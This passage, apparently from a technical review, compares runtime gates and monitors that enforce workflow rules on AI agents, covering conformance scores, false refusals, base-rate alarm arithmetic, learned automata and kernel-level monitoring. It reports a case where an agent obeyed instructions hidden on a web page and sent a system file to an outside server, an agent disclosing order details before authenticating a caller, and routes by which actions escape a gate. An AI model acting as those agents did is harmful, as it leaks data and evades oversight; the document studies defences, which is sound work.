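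Conformance can also be high because an agent achieves very little. With AgentSpec, GPT-5.4-mini followed all the rules on 93% of the Toolathlon tasks but completed only one of the 43, and broke a rule on that one. SOTERIA's score was perfect, but one agent, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote files only 62 times across the Toolathlon tasks with it, compared with 281 times without a guard. Some of the missing writes may have been unnecessary, but fewer writes also mean fewer chances to break a rule about writing.

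Task completion is a useful second measure because the benchmarks score it separately from the rules. If an agent paid a customer too much, for example, the final database would differ from the intended result. The airline upgrade shows that this measure has limits too, since the task called for a cancellation and the agent made one. In a stricter test, people who hadn't seen the rules would examine the traces for anything the airline wouldn't want.

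### Why AgentSpec's scores vary so much

AgentSpec performed well in its developers' own tests and much less well in those of its rivals:

| Who ran the test and wrote the rules | Tasks | AgentSpec's result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Running code | Stopped over 90% of unsafe executions |
| Wang and colleagues | Household robots and self-driving software | Prevented all hazards and legal breaches tested |
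| Kamath and colleagues | Ordinary retail and airline tasks | 65% to 86% conformance |
| He and colleagues | Retail and airline tasks | 62% to 91% conformance |
| He and colleagues | Toolathlon | 47% to 93% conformance |

The tests used different tasks and models, and Wang and colleagues measured the share of dangerous actions stopped instead of the share of runs without a violation. The rival teams also wrote AgentSpec's rules themselves, and those rules determine what it can stop.

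The Toolathlon results suggest that some of the rules were lost or altered in translation. With Claude Opus 4.6, conformance was 46.5% with AgentSpec and 55.8% with no guard. A monitor that checked all the same rules before each call should have prevented every forbidden call. Rules that require a later step, such as reading a file back, may account for some of the remaining violations, because a monitor that can only refuse calls can't enforce them.

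Kamath and colleagues offer another explanation, that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the data behind the tools, such as who owns an order. AgentSpec's language has no built-in way to do this, but a programmer writes each condition as a function, which could in principle query a database or search the trace. The rival teams' low scores for AgentSpec may therefore partly reflect how much work they put into these functions. The scores do show that AgentSpec leaves more of that work to the rule's author than Agent-C does.

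Chance also affects the scores. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, AgentSpec's conformance was 84% in He and colleagues' main test but averaged 91.2% over their five repeated runs. The comparison would be fairer if each system's developers wrote its rules from the same policy document and someone else scored the traces.

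## What happens to the task when a step is blocked?

When a gate blocks a refund, the agent still has to resolve the customer's request. It may do the missing check and try again, look for another way to complete the task, or give up. Elkoussy and Perez used AgentLTL, their language for workflow rules, to test the effect of blocking calls. Blocking usually made agents follow the procedure more closely, but also usually made them less likely to reach the right answer.

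### How AgentLTL scores a run

AgentLTL gives each rule $i$ a weight $w_i$. If $G$ is the set of all rules and $V$ the set of rules that the finished trace breaks, the compliance score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_{i \in G} w_i}$$

Suppose the shop gives a weight of 4 to the rule "no R unless E has come before it", 3 to "an N must eventually follow every R" and 1 to "the refund may not exceed the order total". The faulty run I, L, R, N breaks only the first rule, so it scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

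Elkoussy and Perez use similar weights, with 4 for the overall sequence and 1 for exact arguments, so that one early arithmetic error doesn't greatly lower the score of an otherwise orderly run. A shop would probably want to weight the amount more heavily, since a 900-euro refund on a 90-euro order would still score 0.875 here. Each rule counts only once, so a run with one unchecked refund scores the same as a run with forty.

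The gate applies only the rules that an unfinished trace can definitively break, and leaves the others, such as the notification rule, to the final check.

### Three responses to a broken rule

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on synthetic tasks from twelve templates. The tools had meaningless names such as "tool_a" and did simple arithmetic. In one template, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results with a fourth. The tasks needed between 2 and 50 calls. For each task, a program first carried out the procedure correctly, and the rules came from that reference trace. Each model did 360 runs in each of three settings:

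- *no intervention*: the software only scores the finished trace;
- *block-and-warn*: the gate refuses the call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged;
- *soft-block*: the gate refuses the call and explains why, and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

The table shows the average compliance score and the share of correct answers.

| Model | Compliance, no intervention | Compliance, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block | Correct, no intervention | Correct, block-and-warn | Correct, soft-block |
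|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
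| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, from 0.596 to 0.867, but its compliance fell to 0.530 under soft-block. The paper's text describes soft-block as the worst setting for four models, but its table shows this for only three: Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6.

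A stricter gate can lower compliance because many of the rules require a step, and a run that ends early never gets to it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the pass rate for rules about taking the right branch fell from 65% to 21% under soft-block, probably because many runs ended before the agent reached the branch.

Accuracy fell for all seven models under soft-block. Under block-and-warn, it fell for five and rose for two, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose gains were large enough to raise the average by about two percentage points. Elkoussy and Perez write that block-and-warn helps most models on both compliance and accuracy, but their figures don't support the claim about accuracy.

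DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell the most under block-and-warn. Without intervention, it got 94.4% of the answers right while often departing from the prescribed order. The tools change nothing outside the calculation, so a run can still reach the right number in a different order, and blocking a step then interrupts a run that would have succeeded. In the refund workflow, the order itself matters, so blocking an out-of-order step could be justified even if the task fails as a result.

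Even the rules may not have justified some of the refusals. About 92% of the roughly 135,000 interventions under block-and-warn concerned either arguments taken from the prompt or the overall sequence. As published, the argument rules require only that some call in the trace has the right arguments, and the sequence rules require only that the required calls appear in order somewhere in the trace. A later call could still satisfy either kind, so by the paper's definition both belong in the final check, but the software apparently applied a stricter test.

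Under block-and-warn, an agent that is sure of its call can override a false alarm by repeating it. The agents did so after only 0.2% to 4% of warnings, depending on the type of rule, so the override lets few legitimate calls through. It would also let an agent issue an unchecked refund by asking twice, so a shop that needs a guarantee can't use this setting for R.

Training may reduce the number of refusals. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the compliance score as half of its reward. On the twelve templates, its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and its compliance score from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average run fell from 50.5 calls to 9.1. At that level of compliance, a gate would still have many broken rules to handle.

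### False refusals in long runs

Suppose a gate wrongly refuses each legitimate step with probability $f$, independently of the others. A correct run of $n$ steps then finishes unhindered with probability

$$(1-f)^n$$

With $f$ = 1%, a five-step refund avoids a false refusal about 95% of the time. A 50-step run avoids one only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), and a 200-step run of forty refunds about 13% of the time. To bring the 50-step run up to 95%, the gate's false refusal rate would have to fall to about one step in a thousand.

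A run with a blocked step needn't fail, though. If the agent finds a legitimate way round nine out of ten false refusals, only 0.1% of steps end the task, and the 50-step run succeeds about 95% of the time again. Helping agents recover can therefore help as much as making the gate more accurate. SOTERIA (He et al.) does this by showing the agent the remaining steps of its plan.

The independence assumption is doubtful for gates that apply fixed rules. Such a gate blocks the same legitimate step every time, as it does when the manager waives the eligibility check for a loyal customer, so false blocks cluster in a few kinds of run. More runs finish without a false block than the formula predicts for the same average rate, but retrying doesn't help in the affected runs.

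Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against a written policy, on ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-32B as the agent. The share of runs that followed the policy rose from 38% without a guard to 77% with it, but the share that followed the policy and also completed the task fell from 26% to 10%, so most of the runs that followed the policy with the guard left the task unfinished. The figures don't show how much of the drop came from false refusals and how much from other causes, such as correct refusals from which the agent never recovered.

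### When stopping does damage

The arithmetic tools in the AgentLTL experiment have no lasting effects, so a run can stop at any point without harm. But Elkoussy and Perez warn that with real transactions, ending a run partway can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's agent to move her to a later flight. The agent cancels the old booking and then tries to make the new one, but the gate blocks it because the payment card isn't in her profile. Blocking the new booking is correct, but the passenger now has no flight. In the refund case, a gate that halts the run just after R leaves the customer with money she doesn't know about, and the gate can't reverse the payment.

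It helps to put every check that might fail before the first step that is hard to undo. The airline agent could check the card and book the new seat before it cancels the old one. Someone has to write this order into the workflow model, because a gate that checks each call in isolation will let the agent cancel first.

### Warning, asking, holding and undoing

AgentLTL can also log a warning and let the call run, which is the mildest alternative to refusing it. This is suitable when an agent repeats a harmless lookup.

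A gate can also hold a call for a person to review, who can quickly approve the manager's exception. But a reviewer who gets too many requests may start approving them without looking. If one call in a thousand is forbidden and the gate also flags 1% of legitimate calls, the reviewer sees about ten legitimate calls for every forbidden one.

Holding back a call, as Ligatti and colleagues' monitors do, leaves time to check it. If the shop collects its refunds and pays them out each evening, it has several hours to find any that skipped the eligibility check. It can then prevent a bad payment instead of only detecting it afterward, but every customer waits longer for a refund.

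Once a step has taken effect, there are two ways to undo it. Rolling back restores the earlier state as if the step had never happened. Databases can do this for a transaction they haven't yet made final, and an agent that edits files can keep a copy of each one from before the edit. Rolling back stops working once someone else has acted on the change. Compensating means taking a new action that offsets the old one, such as charging a card again after a mistaken refund.

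The standard model for compensation comes from database research. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for transactions so long that locking the data until the end would hold up everyone else. A saga consists of smaller transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$, each of which takes effect at once. Each $T_i$ that may need undoing has a compensating transaction $U_i$. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

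$$T_1, \dots, T_n \qquad\text{or}\qquad T_1, \dots, T_j,\, U_j, \dots, U_1$$

A saga either completes, or the system undoes the finished steps in reverse order. In the refund workflow, I, L and E only read data and need no compensation, while compensating for R takes a charge for the same amount. But if the notification fails because the email address is wrong, reversing a correct refund would make no sense. Sagas can also recover forwards, by resuming from a saved point and completing the remaining steps. In this case, the shop should find another way to send the notice.

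Forward recovery also works for the skipped check. When a live checker detects the sequence I, L, R, it can halt the agent and have other software do E late. If the customer is eligible, nothing needs to be reversed; otherwise, the shop charges the card again.

Compensation rarely restores the original situation completely. The customer may have spent the money or closed the card, and a sent email can't be taken back. The workflow model must also permit the compensating steps. A gate that enforces the graph I → L → E → R → N would block the new charge because the graph has no such step.

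### Refuse first or repair later?

Whether to refuse a doubtful call depends on what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the call is really unwanted, $F$ the cost of refusing a legitimate call, and $H$ the cost of allowing an unwanted one, including the repair and any damage the repair can't reach. Refusing is cheaper on average when $pH > (1-p)F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{F+H}$$

Suppose a false refusal costs the shop 5 euros in staff time. If the agent issues store credit that the shop can cancel for 2 euros, the gate should refuse only when the call is more than 71% likely to be wrong. If the agent sends 900 euros to a card and the shop cannot recover the money, the gate should refuse when that likelihood is above about 0.6%. The 71% threshold assumes that the shop notices the mistake before the customer spends the credit. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the harder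 it can be to undo even a reversible step.

| Step | Can the shop undo it? | Response when a breach is possible but uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file with a saved copy | Yes, until someone uses the new version | Allow it and restore the copy if necessary |
| Issuing store credit | Yes, until the customer spends it | Allow it and cancel the credit if necessary |
| Refunding a card | Only with a new charge, which may fail | Hold or refuse |
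| Emailing a customer | No, a second email can only correct the first | Hold or refuse |
| Showing order details to a caller | No | Refuse until the caller has proved who she is |

The last row shows that a step can be irreversible even if it changes no data. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, an agent under DynaGuard looked up an order and disclosed its details before it had authenticated the customer. An alarm raised right after the disclosure could not have undone it.

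### How much time and money checking takes

Testing a call against written rules takes little computation compared with running a language model. In tests by He and colleagues, the median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it. They attribute the difference to mistakes the monitor prevents. The tool also doesn't run when a call is refused, which saves time, so the comparison doesn't show how long the check itself takes.

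Heavier methods slow the agent noticeably. In a test by Kamath and colleagues, the time for an ordinary task rose from 333 seconds to 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard. These times cover the whole conversation, including the agent's further attempts after a refusal. DynaGuard also needed a second language model, which raised peak graphics memory from 68 to 81 gigabytes, compared with 70 for Agent-C.

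SOTERIA writes a new plan after each customer message, which adds a delay that customers may notice. With Claude Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, planning took a median of 2.7 seconds per turn, and 8 seconds or more in about one turn in a hundred. The average cost of a task rose from $0.32 without a guard to $0.80. But SOTERIA completed more tasks, so the cost per task completed without a violation rose less, from about $0.61 to $0.90.

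On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, SOTERIA reduced the average cost per task with the same model from $0.97 to $0.43. The cost per task completed without a violation fell from about $8.40 to $2.30. If tasks completed with violations also count, the saving is smaller, from about $3.20 to $2.30 per completed task, and SOTERIA completes fewer tasks.

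## Where does the workflow model come from, and what if it is wrong?

Even a fast, inexpensive and reliable gate can refuse the wrong calls if its workflow model is wrong. People who know the procedure can write the workflow model, a language model can draft it from the written policy for people to correct, or software can learn it from records of past runs.

### Experts who write the model themselves

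Compliance research still mostly uses workflow models written by hand, as Klessascheck and Pufahl's review showed. An expert who knows that a rule matters can include it even if no run has ever broken it. Her typical mistake is to describe how the procedure should go and forget the exceptions, such as a manager's waiver for a loyal customer.

A conformance score alone won't reveal such an omission. When few cases conform, as in Zaman and colleagues' loan data, either most cases departed from the procedure or the model left out much of the normal work. Someone has to look at the deviations to find out which.

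Elkoussy and Perez recommend writing rules in terms of the tools and their arguments. A rule such as "No call to the refund tool without an earlier call to the eligibility tool for the same order" leaves little doubt about which events count. But whoever writes such a rule must know both the policy and the software.

### A language model drafts the rules and people correct them

For SOTERIA, He and colleagues had a language model draft the formal rules from the policy document and the tool descriptions. They then checked the drafts by hand and wrote any missing rules themselves. They also went through the policy clause by clause to confirm that they had at least one formula for every rule about changing data that a trace of tool calls can show.

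This took a few hours for each benchmark, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the drafts. It produced 24 formulas for the airline tasks, 33 for the retail tasks and 41 for Toolathlon. That is little work for a procedure that an agent will carry out thousands of times. But the first review didn't find every mistake, and He and colleagues corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing their experimental results. They therefore improved the rules after seeing how agents behaved on the test tasks. A shop would have to find such mistakes in its live runs.

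Some published formulas are still looser than the sentences they translate. One airline rule requires a change of flights to keep the same origin and destination. Its formula is satisfied if the agent has searched for flights on the reservation's route, or if it changes the cabin class at the same time. Because the formula doesn't compare the new flights with the route, on its own it would let an agent handling a Rome to Paris reservation search for flights on that route and then rebook the passenger to Madrid. Another rule lets passengers with basic economy tickets change only their cabin, but its formula accepts any change of flights that comes with a change of cabin.

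Part of the difficulty is grounding, or linking the words of a policy to the right events in the trace. "Contact the customer" could refer to an email, a chat message or a phone call. Elkoussy and Perez, citing the VLTL-Bench benchmark, describe grounding as a persistent problem in translating natural language into temporal logic. They write their rules in terms of tools partly to avoid it.

The AgentSpec rules that o1 wrote for household robots missed almost three in ten hazards when no human corrected them. Those rules weren't in temporal logic, so the result is only a rough guide to how well models translate policies about the order of actions.

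A large set of formulas may contain mistakes even when each formula is very likely to be right. If each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the probability that all 24 airline formulas are right is about 62% (0.98²⁴). For all 98 formulas across the three benchmarks, it is about 14%.

### How software learns a model from past runs

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, learn a directly-follows automaton, which records only which step has come directly after which. Suppose the shop has traces of 100 refunds. In 98 of them the agent did I, L, E, R, N, and in two it skipped the check and did I, L, R, N. The software builds the automaton in three stages:

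1. It arranges the traces in a prefix tree, where runs share a branch for as long as their steps agree. All 100 runs share I and L. Then 98 continue to E, and two go straight to R.
2. It merges all points in the tree that runs reached by the same step. The tree has one R that follows a check and another that doesn't, and these become a single state.
3. It deletes any transition that occurred only once, unless a run has no other way to continue from that state.

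The result has one state for each kind of step, plus a starting state, so the refund automaton has six:

| After | The next step may be (number of runs) |
|---|---|
| Start | I (100) |
| I | L (100) |
| L | E (98) or R (2) |
| E | R (98) |
| R | N (100) |

A new run conforms if every pair of neighbouring steps appears in this table.

### A model that is too loose and too strict

The learned model accepts the faulty run I, L, R, N because two earlier runs made the same mistake. It rejects I, L, L, E, R, N, which the shop wants to allow, because the agent repeats a lookup that timed out and no earlier run did that.

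Deleting rare transitions helps only by luck, because the software deletes transitions based on frequency, and a mistake can be as rare as a valid route. If just one past run had skipped the check, the third stage would have removed the transition from L to R, and the model would require the check. But the same stage would also have removed the repeated lookup, which is valid, if it had occurred in just one past run.

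Removing all the faulty runs from the log isn't enough either. Suppose every agent did the check, but some then looked up the order again to confirm the amount, giving the run I, L, E, L, R, N. The transition from L to R is now legitimate. Because the automaton tracks only the latest step, it will also accept I, L, R, N, which skips the check and which no agent has ever done.

The software could merge fewer states and retain more information, but then it would reject more valid runs. Cho and colleagues compared several learning algorithms on 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. One algorithm, EDSM, merged everything into a single state that accepts any sequence, much like a flower model. Another, RPNI, reached its 120-second time limit with 59,510 states, and on average its model could follow only about 65% of the steps in a new run. The directly-follows automaton had 25 states and could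 follow 99.9%.

None of these algorithms can be relied on to find the right model, because examples of permitted behaviour are not, in general, enough to identify the rules behind it. E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967. A learner also needs counterexamples, or someone who can answer questions about what is forbidden. The shop's log has neither, and it mixes correct runs with faulty ones, so not all of its examples show permitted behaviour.

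### What the learned automata could detect

Cho and colleagues tested their method on twelve public datasets, which contain between 184 and 8,337 runs of agents that write code, browse the web, operate computers or serve customers. They learned each automaton from 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. The automata had between 7 and 43 states, took less than a second to build, and on average could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in unseen runs.

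However, whether a run fitted the automaton did not predict whether the agent had completed its task. The AUROC was about 0.50, meaning that the score ranked a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one about half the time, which is no better than guessing. The software had learned from successes and failures together, so it accepted both. On the customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, automata built separately from the successful and the failed runs even had the same structure.

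The automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real sequences with their steps shuffled. They were worse at detecting a missing step, which is the fault in the refund example. When Cho and colleagues deleted one step from a run, the automata for τ²-bench still accepted it in 20% of retail cases, 23% of airline cases and 39% of telecom cases. Many of these deletions may have been harmless, but the automata contain no information about which steps matter.

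Predictions improved greatly when a classifier also used details such as message lengths, error rates and how unusual each transition was. Its AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 on the eight datasets of real runs with usable labels. In most of these datasets, the labels show whether the agent completed its task, not whether it broke a rule, so a refund agent that skips the check but pays the right customer would count as a success.

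### Learning from data flow instead of order

One call may follow another because it uses the first call's result, or only because the agent happened to make them in that order. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) therefore requires one call to come before another only if the later call contains a value that must have come from the earlier one. If the value has another possible source, the system records a suspected link but imposes no order. TraceCompiler turns repeated runs of a task into a program that can do the task with little help from a language model. Such a program could also serve as a workflow model.

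El Yadouni and Li tested a simplified, fully automatic version of this rule on 15,775 known dependencies in T1, a set of computer-generated travel dialogues. It found 94.3% of the dependencies, and 92.8% of those it reported were real. When they treated every pair of neighbouring calls as a dependency, only 58.4% were real. But the simplified version rarely excluded other sources. An average of 8.2 candidates remained for each value, and it picked the most recent. When it picked at random instead, only 40.3% of the reported dependencies were real, so the result is better evidence for picking the most recent candidate than for the exclusion rule.

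They also compiled a workflow from three simulated runs in which an agent requests money through Venmo, a payment app. The runs had used 34 calls between them, and the workflow needed 11. To test it on new cases, they limited it to the routes seen in two of the runs and tested it on the third, repeating this for each run. It passed all seven tests in two of the cases but only one of seven in the third, for a total of 15 out of 21. In the third case, the recipient was in the user's phone contacts but not in her Venmo friends list, and neither of the other runs had used the phone. The workflow stopped without requesting any money, which is safe, but it rejected a valid route because the other runs hadn't included it. The test also relied on hand-written code to interpret the requests, so the score doesn't measure TraceCompiler alone.

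In another task, an agent had to update a playlist from a to-do list. TraceCompiler withheld a workflow because the traces didn't show whether the agent was adding songs or removing them. Flagging this kind of missing evidence is useful because a person can then supply the answer.

Data flow also misses a dependency in the refund workflow. The refund needs an order number and an amount, which both come from the lookup. The eligibility check returns only "yes" or "no", and no argument of the refund contains that answer, so the data doesn't show that the check must come first. TraceCompiler has a separate label for steps that a policy requires, but someone has to provide the policy. The shop could also have the check return an approval code that the refund tool requires, so that the dependency appears in the data flow.

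### Predicting a violation with a Markov chain

ProbGuard (2026), by the three AgentSpec researchers and Jiali Wei, estimates how likely a run is to reach an unsafe state soon. Its developers first write down the facts that matter, such as "there is a fork in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". Each combination of facts is a state. From past runs, the software estimates the probability $P(s,s')$ that state $s$ leads directly to state $s'$. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps is

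$$p_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,p_{k-1}(s')$$

where $p$ is always 1 for an unsafe state, and $p_0$ is 0 for every other state. The monitor intervenes when this probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

In the shop's 100 past refunds, two agents went straight from the lookup to the refund, so the estimated risk of an unchecked refund right after any lookup is about 2%. With a threshold of 1%, the monitor would raise an alarm in every run, and 98 of 100 alarms would be false, while with a threshold of 5% it would never raise one. A prediction is useful only if some recognisable state makes the violation much more likely, for example if agents usually skip the check after a customer has complained three times.

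ProbGuard's own evaluation covers self-driving software and household robots. Cho and colleagues reimplemented it to predict failed tasks on five of their datasets. With the best of 20 settings for each dataset, it reached an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.72, compared with 0.70 to 0.94 for their own method. But they had no hand-written facts for these tasks, so they used the latest step as the state instead. The comparison therefore shows how well a Markov chain does without the expert knowledge that ProbGuard relies on.

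### When tools or policies change

A correct model can become wrong when the tools change. Suppose the shop's payment provider replaces the refund tool with one that has a different name. If the model is a graph, it blocks every refund because the new tool isn't in it, and the shop notices within minutes. If the model is the rule "no R unless E has come before it", it allows every refund made with the new tool without a check, because the rule covers only the old tool. The shop may not notice for months, unless the model also has a closed list of permitted tools.

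Now suppose the shop starts to require a manager's approval for refunds above 100 euros. A model learned from last year's runs accepts large refunds without approval and flags the approval as an unknown step. An expert can add the new rule on the day the policy changes, whereas the learner has to wait for new runs, and someone has to discard the old ones. Cho and colleagues show how long the wait can be. If a model has $r$ transitions, each of which occurs in at least a share $p$ of runs, the software will have seen them all with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ after

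$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent runs. For SWE-agent, with 51 transitions, $p$ = 1% and $\delta$ = 5%, that is about 693 runs. If the rarest valid route occurs only once in a thousand runs, it is ten times as many.

Continuous learning shortens the wait, but if an update makes the agent regularly skip the eligibility check, the model will soon treat the skip as normal.

A compiled workflow can be more fragile than the agent it replaces. An agent that reads a tool's documentation before each use may adapt when the tool changes. TraceCompiler removes those lookups to save calls, and El Yadouni and Li warn that a changed tool can then cause wrong actions without raising an error. They have no way to mark a workflow as out of date.

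SOTERIA detects some changes in tools but none in policy. After each call, it compares the result with the tool's formal description and aborts the run if the two disagree, for example if the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active. A shop could also record which policy clause and which tool version each rule depends on. Whenever either changes, it could retest the rules on a fixed set of good and bad traces, as in the supplier test that Rozinat and van der Aalst describe.

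### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the shop's agents make 100,000 calls a day and 10 of them are unintended. A monitor detects 95% of unintended calls and raises a false alarm on 1% of legitimate ones. On an average day, the result is:

| | Calls | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended | 10 | 9.5 |
| Legitimate | 99,990 | about 1,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. If a person needs two minutes for each, the shop needs about 34 hours of work a day to find nine or ten bad calls. In general, if a share $b$ of calls is unintended, the monitor detects a share $d$ of those, and it flags a share $f$ of the legitimate calls, then the share of alarms that are real is

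$$\frac{db}{db + f(1-b)}$$

Better detection hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all ten would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. Running a second check with the same error rates on only the flagged calls would leave about nine real alarms and ten false ones, but only if the two checks' errors are independent.

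The same arithmetic can make a weak monitor look good when failures are common. Cho and colleagues built a simple monitor that stops SWE-agent when it appears to be stuck in a loop. The monitor flagged 95.5% of the failed runs, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have been correct almost as often. Given these figures, the monitor must also have flagged about 84% of the successful runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

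A stricter version caught 45.1% of the failures, and 95.6% of its alarms were correct. The paper describes its false alarm rate as near zero, but the figures imply that it flagged roughly one in ten successful runs. If the error rates stayed the same for an agent that fails once in 100 runs, about 96% of the alarms would be false.

### Exact rules make different mistakes

An exact rule always gives the same verdict on the same trace. The rule "No R unless E has come before it" flags a refund only when no check came before it, so if the software works, every alarm is a real breach of the rule. An alarm can still be false in the sense that the shop wanted the refund. The base-rate calculation applies as before, but the causes of the false alarms can be identified.

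Suppose a gate refuses 1,000 legitimate calls a day because its model forbids a second call to look up an order. One correction to the model ends all 1,000 refusals, and the gate still stops every unchecked refund. A statistical monitor usually can't be corrected this way. The shop can raise the monitor's threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more unintended calls.

A monitor with 95% detection misses about one unintended call in twenty, whereas a set of rules that never mentions exports misses every unintended export. A learned automaton can have both weaknesses, because it applies its transitions as strictly as any rule but learned them from whatever happened to be in the log.

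For these reasons, reviewed, exact rules are the better basis for a gate, where a false alarm means a refused refund. A statistical score is better for choosing which finished runs a person should read, since a false alarm there wastes only a few minutes. The learned automaton can help improve the rules. The manager can see from it that two agents went straight from the lookup to the refund, and she can say whether that was a mistake or an exception the rules should allow.

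## Which unintended actions does a conforming trace hide?

A rule can only be tested against what the trace records. Even with correct rules and a working gate, the refund agent can produce the conforming trace I, L, E, R, N and still do something the shop would have stopped. The problem may be inside a call, outside the recorded calls, in another agent's trace, or in a fact that nobody recorded.

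### One call can stand for many operations

Suppose a coding agent has to edit the code, build the program, run the tests and submit the result. The trace records the build as a single call to a "run command" tool. That command may start a compiler, download libraries and delete old files. The trace is enough to check a rule such as "no submission without tests", but not the rule "send no files outside the company", because it has no event for sending a file.

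Monitoring the kernel, the core of the operating system, gives a more detailed record than an agent's log because the kernel starts every process (a running program) and handles every file access and network connection. The security company Sysdig claims that about seven processes are visible at the kernel for each action an agent logs, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. Sysdig sells a kernel-monitoring product, and the article gives no sample or method for the figure. Most of those processes are presumably ordinary work such as compiling, so the figure indicates how much detail an agent's log omits, not how often agents misbehave.

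Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, join the two views. Their software reads the agent's exchanges with the language model, records kernel events, and links the two using three clues:

- the agent, or a program it started, launched the process;
- the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response;
- the same file name, address or command appears in both.

In one test, an agent building a program followed instructions hidden on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. The monitoring software captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second language model concluded that the actions did not fit the task. Zheng and colleagues present the detection as a case study and give no false alarm rate, so it's unclear how often the second model would flag a legitimate build. In three timing tests, the monitoring slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

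Kernel records are also hard to compare with a workflow, because a single step such as "build the program" corresponds to hundreds of events. *Combining Abstract Argumentation and Machine Learning for Efficiently Analyzing Low-Level Process Event* (2025) describes how this gap hinders standard conformance checking. Software can merge the events into larger steps, but according to *INEXA* (2024), this limits all later analysis to the chosen level of detail. If the company merges everything that happens during a build into one step, the trace again hides the outgoing file. Without merging, legitimate work can look suspicious. The security company Sophos found that its detection rules fired on AI agents because some of their activity resembled an intruder's.

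A practical compromise is to check the order of steps on the coarse trace and enforce a few bans in the kernel. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a design like this, which checks the proposed call, determines which low-level operations the tool should need, and has the kernel restrict the tool to those. This limits a tool whose code does more than described. The design can't detect whether a permitted operation serves the task, so a build that needs the network could still send the wrong file.

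### A gate judges only what passes through it

An unwanted action may also leave no call in the trace. Schneider's proof about halting monitors assumes that every relevant step reaches the monitor. Anderson (1972) had already set out this requirement in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. It describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Any programs exempt from the checks become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards. Anderson judged one commercial operating system of the time, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too large to meet these standards.

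For the shop, "always invoked" means that money can move only through the gated refund tool. If the agent can reach the payment service another way, a refund may have taken place even if the trace contains no R. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced checks from voluntary ones, which the agent's own code calls and may skip. They concede that even enforced checks depend on the agent staying inside the governed environment, and they leave agents that write and run code as an open problem.

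The shop can narrow the gap by moving the check to the payment account, so that the payment service accepts only requests the gate has approved. An auditor can also compare the traces with a record the agent can't edit, such as the bank statement. Every refund on the statement should match exactly one R, and a refund without one shows that there is a route the gate doesn't cover. This comparison comes too late to stop the refund, and it misses actions that aren't recorded elsewhere, which may include reading a customer's file.

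A clean gate log is therefore weak evidence about actions outside the gate. Anderson similarly argued that if a team hired to break into a computer system fails, the system's security is still unknown.

### The right steps with the wrong data

Now suppose every action does appear in the trace. The agent handles Anna's return in the correct order, I, L, E, R, N, but pays the money to Ben's card. Most published methods couldn't detect this mistake. The literature review *Conformance checking* (2020) counted 31 articles that dealt with order alone and six that also covered matters such as time, roles or data.

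An argument check compares the values in a call with a rule or with earlier calls. It can require that the card in R belong to the customer from I. But if the agent identifies Ben instead of Anna at the start, every later call refers to Ben and the check passes.

A state check compares the call with the shop's records, as Agent-C does when it looks up the original payment method. If the website has separately recorded that Anna is logged in, a state check can catch the mix-up. But it can't catch an error in the records themselves, so if a warehouse worker has scanned the wrong parcel as returned, a refund that nobody should get will pass the check.

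### Tracking where the data came from

A third method follows each value back to its source because, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), harm can arise from what influenced an action even when the action's content looks harmless.

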